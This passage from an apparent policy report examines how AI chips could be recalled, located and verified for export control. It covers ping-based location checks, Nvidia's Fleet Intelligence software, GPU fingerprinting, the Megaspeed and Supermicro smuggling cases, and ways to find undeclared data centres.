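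Carriers elsewhere had moved sooner to block the phones from their networks. Android Authority reported that New Zealand carriers arranged to cut off all remaining Note 7s on November 18, when a few hundred were in use, though the phones could still connect to Wi-Fi. In Canada, where owners had returned 90% of about 39,000 phones, Samsung planned to disable Wi-Fi and Bluetooth as well as mobile service, according to Android Central's *Canadians won't be able to use a Note 7 on any network*.

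### Nvidia's tablet recall

Nvidia also recalled a consumer device, its 8-inch Shield tablet, in July 2015 because the battery could overheat. The recall covered about 83,000 tablets in the United States and another 5,000 in Canada, according to CPSC's *NVIDIA Recalls Tablet Computers Due to Fire Hazard* (2015). Nvidia offered free replacements. In Compliance's *NVIDIA Tablets Recalled due to Fire Hazard* reports that Nvidia knew of four batteries that had overheated, two of which had damaged flooring.

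In the United States, Nvidia's tablet recall was less than a twentieth the size of Samsung's. Nvidia had sold the tablets for $300 to $400 through retailers such as Amazon, Best Buy and GameStop, so other companies dealt with the buyers, as they often do with its AI chips.

### How other consumer recalls turn out

According to a CPSC notice, the agency can require a company to act on a product that presents a "substantial product hazard", but companies conduct most recalls voluntarily, under a plan agreed with the agency. In July 2017, CPSC staff presented an analysis of 865 closed cases from 2013 to 2016 (*Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts*, 2018). Companies had refunded, repaired or replaced about 65% of all the recalled products, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands.

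The gap arises because the 65% includes goods still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, where they are easy to find and pull back. AI chips not yet installed would be similarly easy to recall, so a recall could achieve a respectable overall rate while reaching very few of the chips in use.

The 6% figure is also flawed because it leaves out people who threw the product away or stopped using it, and counts people who asked for a repair kit even if they never fitted it. Charles Samuels, a lawyer at the workshop, argued that the CPSC should compare corrections with the number of products still in use, not the number sold. Nancy Cowles of the advocacy group Kids In Danger raised the opposite concern, that counting only closed cases leaves out recalls that are going badly.

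Other studies give higher figures, though these are still far below what Samsung achieved. A CPSC report to Congress found that in 32 recalls, about 25% of the people believed to be using the product contacted the company. Kids In Danger's *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (2024) found that companies had corrected 22% of recalled children's products held by consumers. The underlying records are incomplete. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that only 61% of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their required monthly progress reports.

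### What changes the response

Direct contact with owners is associated with the largest difference in correction rates in the CPSC's data. The consumer correction rate was about 50% when a company could show that it was able to contact all or nearly all buyers by post, email or telephone, compared with 6% when the recall relied on a press release. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) therefore made better direct notice a priority for the agency, with ideas such as registering products at the checkout. The comparison probably overstates the effect of direct contact itself, since companies are more likely to know who bought an expensive product.

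Correction rates also rose with price, from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. The rate for products costing $1,000 to $4,999 was only 15%, but it would have been about 33% without one poor recall of 1.6 million units. A phone costing almost $900 should therefore have a higher correction rate than a toy, but price alone does not come close to explaining a rate of 97%.

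The CPSC's staff also found that people responded more when they could choose between remedies, as Note 7 owners could. The staff did not measure the effect of refund size, so Volkswagen's diesel buyback is better evidence that generous terms help. Samsung probably also benefited because the phone was new. Recalls of newer cars get a better response, and the Note 7 had been on sale for less than two months when Samsung dropped it.

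Products that CPSC staff had formally judged to be higher-risk had lower correction rates than those in its "Fast Track" programme, which companies enter voluntarily. The difference may reflect how willing the companies were to act, since Fast Track recalls also include serious hazards such as the Note 7.

Two recalls of emergency transmitters, which people wear to call for help, came closer to the Note 7. Each involved about 200,000 units, all already with consumers, and both had very high correction rates. The companies knew how to contact every user, and the users badly needed the device to work.

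### Which of Samsung's advantages would apply to chips

Samsung and the carriers could reach nearly every owner through a billing account or on the phone's screen. Sellers could reach the owners of most AI chips even more easily, because five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. The owners of chips that have passed through resellers are harder to trace, like shoppers who paid cash. Sending a warning to those chips would not help much, because it would go to the operator's technicians, who may already know about the recall and have decided not to comply.

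Note 7 owners also gave up very little, because they could exchange the phone at a shop for another that did the same job and get a credit on their bill. If a cloud company's chips were recalled, a refund of the purchase price would not cover the income it lost while waiting for replacements. If the recall were meant to reduce the world's computing power, the company would not get replacements at all.

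Note 7 owners had a further reason to cooperate, since the battery might burn them or their homes. Owners of AI chips would have a similar reason to fix a security hole that exposed their customers' data. An export rule or a treaty would not protect owners in this way, so the government would have to pay or compel them to comply.

Remote disabling worked on phones partly because a phone needs a carrier. Customers who avoided Samsung's update still had to connect to Verizon's network to make a call, which gave Verizon a second way to act. By contrast, AI chips in a data centre can keep training a model over the building's internal network even when every outside connection is closed.

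## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and locating chips by signal delay

One way to estimate an AI chip's location is to send it a message over the internet and time its reply, a method known as delay-based or ping-based location verification. This is the closest substitute for how a mobile carrier roughly locates a phone from the mast it connects to. According to an Nvidia official, the company's monitoring software for data centres, Fleet Intelligence, can estimate a chip's location this way. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that some of its foreign customers must use the software. It covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, about half a per cent of the world's AI chips.

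### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

The method relies on landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known places. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge containing a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark server checks the signature against its record for that chip and notes how long the reply took.
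4. The server converts the time into a distance.

The fresh number stops the owner from replaying an old answer, and the signature shows which chip replied. Without proof of the chip's identity, an owner could move it and leave a decoy behind to answer in its place (Tee and Happel, 2026, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*).

The conversion in the last step uses a simple bound:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

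Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose a cloud company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A signal's round trip over a straight fibre would take 3 milliseconds, but real cables bend and the routers and chip add delay, so it might take 8. The chip must then be within 800 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a round trip to it would take at least 20 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China, but it could be anywhere in peninsular Malaysia, in Singapore or on much of Sumatra.

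| Round trip to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | What follows for a chip declared in Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | The declaration is false, but the chip is not in China |
| 8 milliseconds | 800 km | The chip is not in China and may be where the owner declared it |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | The chip may be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection, or in Shenzhen |

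The method gives only a maximum distance, because many things can delay a reply but nothing can make it travel faster than light. A congested network, for example, makes a chip look further away than it is. As long as the key is safe, such delays can make a result inconclusive but never wrongly confirm that a chip is outside China. A slow reply is therefore not evidence of smuggling.

Using more landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside a circle around each server and so must be where all the circles overlap. If a server in Kuala Lumpur received an answer within 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 km of the city.

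The figure of 100 km per millisecond holds only for fibre. Radio signals, and lasers through air or space, travel about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious operator would allow 150 km per millisecond. The 8-millisecond reply then gives a limit of 1,200 km, which still excludes China.

A timed reply can't pinpoint a chip the way Apple's Find My shows owners where their devices are, though El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the two. Timing is better suited to the software that the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended, which would let owners prove their chips are not in China. GPS would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that it is too easy to fake and that its signals often don't get through data-centre walls.

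### What Fleet Intelligence does

Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service for owners of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia (2026) made it generally available on May 11, at no charge. The customer installs a small background program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings on power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the links between chips to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Operators see their whole fleet on a dashboard and can get alerts when a chip overheats or begins to fail.

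Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change a server's configuration. Fleet Intelligence could therefore help a campaign to locate chips but could not alter them or switch them off.

The service also checks each chip's identity and firmware by attestation. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's current state, which the GPU signs using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces with each firmware version, and returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or whenever the operator requests them. In a recall over a firmware flaw, they would let Nvidia or the owner confirm which chips had the corrected version.

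Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips but does not offer attestation for Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. For Hopper chips, Nvidia has to rely on readings from a server that the owner controls, without a signature from the chip. This is probably a limit of the service and not the hardware, because Hopper chips also have the signing keys of Nvidia's confidential-computing system. The gap matters for export enforcement because Hopper chips were Nvidia's most advanced during the first years of the restrictions on China.

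### What Nvidia discloses about location

In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Blackwell chips were to get the feature first, while Nvidia looked for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

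Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a much simpler system. Operators sort their machines into "compute zones", which are groups in similar locations such as a data centre, state or country. A newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until somebody puts it in a zone. In the agent's manual, *Usage*, the zone is an optional label that the operator can set, overwrite or clear. Neither document gives a way to test whether the label is true.

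A label of this kind is only the owner's declaration, which a timed check is supposed to test. If export officials received nothing more, they would learn about as much as from a letter from the owner. Nvidia may well measure delays on its own servers without documenting it. It has most of what it would need, because an enrolled agent already stores an address for obtaining a nonce, a fresh random number like the one in a challenge. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that when Nvidia announced the new requirement, it did not explain how it would verify locations.

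Press accounts often overstate what the tool can do. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that it could pinpoint where each GPU operates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* credits it only with an approximate location, which is the most a delay measurement could support.

### From option to requirement

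When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it was still in development and optional. Nvidia stressed that customers would install and manage it themselves, and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Jacobs thought an optional tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, benefits Nvidia could withhold from providers that did not enrol. Even with this requirement, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

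On November 30, Nvidia went further and announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power. The stated purpose is to let them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs US export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

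Nvidia gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing or any procedure for enforcing the rule. Its main leverage over a neocloud is presumably that it can withhold the next shipment. That should work on a growing company that buys directly from Nvidia, but it would have little effect on one that already has the chips it wants or buys them from a reseller. An operator can also remove a server from the service with a single command, which the manual provides for retired machines, among other uses. Nvidia would presumably notice that the data had stopped but would not know where the server had gone.

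### How many chips the tool covers

Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 refers to physical GPUs. That is roughly 0.5% of the about 20 million AI chips from all makers that buyers had received by autumn 2025. If Nvidia made only half of those chips, the GPUs would be about 1% of its own total.

The result is similar when measured by computing power. If every covered GPU were a B200, which counts as 2.5 H100s, they would total 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.8% of the roughly 32 million sold by mid-2026. The true share is probably lower because the tool also runs on older chips.

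Nvidia has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, more than the minimum it gives for Fleet Intelligence's coverage. The number of smuggled chips may also exceed that minimum. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Coverage should rise as foreign neoclouds enrol, though there is no public count of their GPUs. The requirement does not cover the five American hyperscalers. That makes sense for export enforcement, since few people suspect companies like Microsoft of smuggling chips, but the organisers of a recall or a treaty would need another way to locate the hyperscalers' chips.

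### What location checks would cost

Cost estimates are low but differ by more than a factor of ten. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimates that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. A larger design with 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 a year each, would cost about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

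The size of the network most likely explains the gap. Spread over four years, $1 million is $250,000 a year, which would pay for ten servers at the higher estimate's price. Ten might be enough to check only whether chips sent to a few known hubs are outside China, because a server in Singapore can confirm this for much of Southeast Asia. Hundreds would be needed to cover the whole world, to tell neighbouring countries apart or to keep working when some of the servers fail.

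Either sum is small compared with the value of the chips. The largest network would cost $12.50 a year per chip if it served a million chips. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español. $300 million would cover the largest network's running costs for 24 years.

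Changing the chips should also be cheap. AI Frontiers reports that the communication hardware is already there, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update.

These estimates leave out the work of following up failed checks. If a million exported chips were due to report every week and one in a thousand failed to do so because of repairs or network faults, staff would have to account for a thousand chips a week. Many would be in the same few buildings, and a phone call would explain most of them, but the staff would probably cost more than the servers.

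### Recognising a chip by its hardware

A timed check depends on proof that the right chip replied. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker who extracted the key could let another machine sign replies as if it were that chip. As an alternative, Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by its tiny manufacturing differences, which would be much harder to copy than a key.

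The test identifies a GPU by the order in which its many processing blocks reach a shared counter. In each round, one thread in every block tries to add one to the counter and records the value it found, which shows its place in the order. The order varies from chip to chip, and the results of many rounds form a fingerprint. The landmark server chooses a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.

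Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through an online marketplace and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They registered eight of every ten runs as the chip's known fingerprints and matched each of the other two to the closest fingerprint on record. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. Taking the better match from a pair of runs identified the right chip every time.

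This is a good result for a first attempt, but the test covered only 24 chips. Even for the paired runs, the 95% confidence interval reaches down to 98.5%, which would allow 15 errors in every 1,000 checks. A real system would have to distinguish a chip from every other chip its owner might substitute for it, and a large owner has tens of thousands. Tee and Happel expect that staying accurate at that scale would require more fingerprints per chip.

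They also did not test whether a chip's fingerprint changes with age, temperature, transport or a power cut. They did not establish that an adversary couldn't simulate a chip or compute its answer faster than expected. They suggest developing many different tests, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next.

The calculation's running time may be the hardest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal needs only 26 milliseconds to go from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If an owner could make the calculation run 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide that round trip. The test could show that a particular chip still exists and is running somewhere, but it could not locate the chip without far tighter control over the timing.

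Registration is a further obstacle for chips already in use. Tee and Happel's scheme takes fingerprints before a chip is sold, and nobody has done this for the millions of chips now installed. Someone would have to run the test on each chip in its server, when other evidence showed which chip it was. Every later check uses up a seed. At eight runs per seed, preparing enough seeds for daily checks over five years would occupy each chip for almost 12 hours. Weekly checks would need less than two.

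### Objections and replies

Hardly anyone disputes the physics. The arguments concern whether knowing a chip's distance would help, and whether smugglers would submit to the check.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be running services for an American company or belong to an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct, and better timing will not resolve it. A location check can detect the movement of hardware, but Chinese companies can also get around export controls by renting computing power abroad, without importing any chips. BIS began to restrict such remote access in November 2026 under a separate rule.

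Hoefer also argues that owners can disable location signals or route them through proxy networks. Rerouting works against systems that infer a country from an internet address, but not against those that time a chip's reply, because the detour takes longer and makes the chip look more distant. Disabling the check is a more serious problem. A chip that stops replying may be broken, in storage or in China, and if a chip never enrolled, no one would notice that it wasn't replying.

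Supporters mostly concede that determined owners could defeat the checks, but argue that the checks would still be useful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill that would make location checks compulsory, accepts that software methods are easier to fake than protections built into the hardware, but argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. AI Frontiers adds that even an imperfect check would give BIS an early signal of where to look. Both points are persuasive for large sites but weaker for a smuggler with a few hundred chips, who has less to fake and attracts less attention.

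Chips or servers sold together could also regularly check that they are still near one another, so that a smuggler would have to take the whole group. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as less intrusive than tracking because it shows that the machines are together without showing where they are. But diversion often involves entire servers or shipments, which would stay together on the way to China.

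Customers may also distrust the software. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Hoefer warns that a database of chip locations would itself be a target for attackers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, another defence of the bill, responds to concerns about surveillance by noting that companies, not government agencies, would hold the location data. That limits what officials can see, but attackers could still hack the companies. Hoefer also objects that honest firms would bear most of the burden. The low cost estimates suggest that this burden would be light, at least for firms that already run monitoring software.

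### Sending a person instead

The older way to locate a chip would be to go and look. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares site visits and video inspections with timed checks, choosing methods that could be ready in about a year.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Which chips are in the building, whether or not they are running | Takes a lot of labour and money, and shows only the situation on that day |
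| Video inspection | The same, with less certainty | The owner can stage the scene or create a synthetic video |
| Timed reply | That a chip is within a certain distance, almost in real time | Works only once the chip is installed, and not during shipping or storage |

Inspectors visiting a site can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose an owner has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 5% of them. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had moved only 1%, the inspector would need to pick about 300 for the same chance. Sampling works only for chips on the list, and only if the owner has no time to bring the missing ones back.

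BIS could not make such visits routine. Avellar describes its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and thinks even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not be enough. Avellar therefore favours methods that companies can carry out themselves. Independent auditors could also do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

Avellar suggests using timed checks first, then sending an inspector or asking for a video when something looks wrong. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reached nearly the same conclusion in *Tracking AI Chips*, its 2026 report on location verification, which judged timed checks and physical inspections to be the two best methods. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found timed checks more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of inspections. Combining the two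 makes sense because a landmark server can verify thousands of honestly declared chips at almost no cost, so inspectors can focus on sites where chips have stopped responding.

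## Megaspeed, Supermicro and chips with no known location

Timed checks and site visits both start from a list of declared chips. Two American investigations concern servers that may have gone missing from such lists between the factory and the data centre. In the Megaspeed case, customs records show more chips arriving than Nvidia's staff saw on their visits. Prosecutors have announced no charges. In the Supermicro case, one of three defendants has admitted helping to send servers to China.

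### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud that operates in Malaysia and Indonesia, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba is one of its main customers. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, from its founding in 2023 until November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by the Thai news site Thairath. Those chips were about 0.7% of all AI chips sold worldwide by autumn 2025. US rules at the time let Megaspeed rent chips to Chinese companies for use outside China. Investigators want to know whether some of the chips themselves went to China.

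Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes a similar gap between Megaspeed's imports and its declared data-centre capacity. Neither gap proves smuggling, because new chips often sit in storage for months until a building is ready for them.

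The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its then chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. Singapore's police are separately investigating suspected breaches of domestic law, and that inquiry was still open in October, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

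In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several entities in Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist, citing the risk of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia*. That is a weaker claim than a finding that diversion happened.

Malaysia's records don't show whether AI chips held by Megaspeed's subsidiary there have left the country. The subsidiary doesn't need a permit to import AI chips, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to export advanced American chips from Malaysia, and the trade ministry never granted one to the subsidiary. Any of its chips that left after that date therefore left illegally, and the ministry and the customs department are trying to find out whether any did.

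Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports that he gave US senators a fuller account in early December. He said Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. But some equipment was still in boxes, and Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let them inspect some of it, so Nvidia's counsel stopped shipments. The two statements are compatible if "deployments" means installed chips, but Nvidia's count would then leave out the boxed equipment, which is the part in doubt.

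Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. It says BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected it in the second half of 2025 and found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. The company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A census could largely resolve the question if it covered the boxed stock and matched serial numbers to import records.

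The strongest evidence that Nvidia's newest servers have reached Shanghai came from loan documents. A Chinese company pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a $14 million loan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. A second company listed a GB200 server when it borrowed $13.5 million.

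Exporting a GB300 rack to China requires a US licence, and it is unclear whether anyone had one. Gigabyte says it complies with the law. The data centres have links to Megaspeed's founder, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted the hardware. Lenders want to know exactly what they are lending against, so export officials may also find loan registers useful for getting serial numbers.

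### The Supermicro case

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people tied to Supermicro, an American server maker. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor. Supermicro says it is not a defendant and is cooperating (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

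The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro delivered the servers, often by way of Taiwan. The buyer then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, while false documents named the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

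The company's purchases from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion, a figure that press accounts often mistakenly give as the value of the smuggled servers. The only amount that prosecutors specifically say reached China is at least $510 million, for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The company accounted for about 5% of Supermicro's revenue over the two years, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

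The defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones. They set these out for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025 and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach serial-number stickers.

Checking a random sample of serial numbers would not have exposed this, because an inspector would have found the expected numbers on the dummy servers. A better test is to switch on the sampled servers and have each chip sign a fresh random number, which a dummy can't do. That requires power and a network connection, so servers still in boxes would have to be unpacked and set up first.

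Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about them remain allegations.

Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The delay followed news that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro. A board-led inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling scheme, but Supermicro published few details. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, according to *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports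 to China* (PBS News, 2026).

### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the published figures measure different things. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, from October 2025, cites experts' estimate of "perhaps hundreds of thousands" but gives no method. Court cases are better documented but cover only the schemes investigators have found. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* reports that by mid-November 2026, federal prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

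| Figure | What it covers | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | Megaspeed's imports beyond what Nvidia saw | Imports compared with Nvidia's site checks |
| At least $510 million, or about 15,000 chips | Servers allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 | Indictment |
| $2.5 billion, or about 74,000 chips | All servers sold to the alleged front company | Indictment |
| Perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips | All smuggling into China | Experts' judgement |
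| More than 450,000 chips | Advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 | Estimate cited by Tavenner |

The chip numbers for the Supermicro case are based on an assumed price of about $34,000 per chip, the average for Megaspeed's imports. The rows can't be added together, because the broad estimates should already include the individual schemes and Megaspeed's extra chips may never have gone to China.

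Nvidia has tended to play down chip diversion. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip*. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and is fairly easy to track. After the Supermicro charges, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition" because it gives diverted systems no service or support, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. In December 2026 Huang acknowledged to senators that some computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China. He said the problem lay far down the supply chain, with the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers.

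The argument about weight is weak, since freight companies move two-ton loads every day and the rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai was a system of this kind. Losing Nvidia's support hurts buyers, but evidently not enough to end the trade.

Whether diversion is insignificant depends on what it is compared with. If smugglers took 450,000 chips, they took about 2% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. But China held only about 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by a count that excluded smuggled chips, so the smuggled chips would have added about 40% to its computing power if each matched an H100. An export office trying to limit China's capacity could not reasonably call the problem small, even if a chipmaker looking at its total sales could.

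### Trackers in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. Windows Central's *Nvidia’s H20 AI GPUs in the spotlight* summarises the report, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server supply chain who said they knew of it. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Officials chose shipments at high risk of diversion, not those going directly to China. Dell said it was unaware of any such government programme, Supermicro would not discuss its security practices, and Nvidia said it does not install secret trackers in its products.

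The trackers were usually in the packaging, so they could reveal a smuggling route but would stop being useful once somebody threw the packaging away. Repacking of the kind alleged in the Supermicro case would remove them early. They also cannot help find the millions of chips that owners unpacked long ago.

### Finding an undeclared site

When records no longer show where chips went, investigators have to look for the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the methods into gathering information and detecting physical signs. Information can come from sales records, building permits, company documents, intelligence sources and whistleblowers. These sources can reveal who bought the chips without giving an address, and there are fewer of them for smaller sites, which have fewer employees and attract less notice.

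The most useful physical sign is cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, which takes large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with a row of towers therefore stands out in a satellite image.

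Smaller sites look much more ordinary:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | How easily it can be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign |

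The main test of satellite detection is a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the sharp drop in detection could begin anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that the classifier always misses small sites, since a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

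Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They don't give a false alarm rate, which matters just as much in a search. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 sites.

The threshold is also set in megawatts, while a limit on AI development would probably apply to computing power. Ten megawatts can power 10,000 H100s, but newer chips do more computing per watt, so a site just below the threshold can hold more H100-equivalents each year.

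Electricity records offer a second way to search, because a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But many sites have such a load. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. At 100 kW, a data centre's load is like that of a mid-sized business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations. Investigators also need the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government could refuse.

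Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show only the outside of the building, and the aircraft need access to the airspace. Intercepting network traffic is of limited use because most of the traffic from training a model stays inside the site. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be placed nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are not suited to searching a country.

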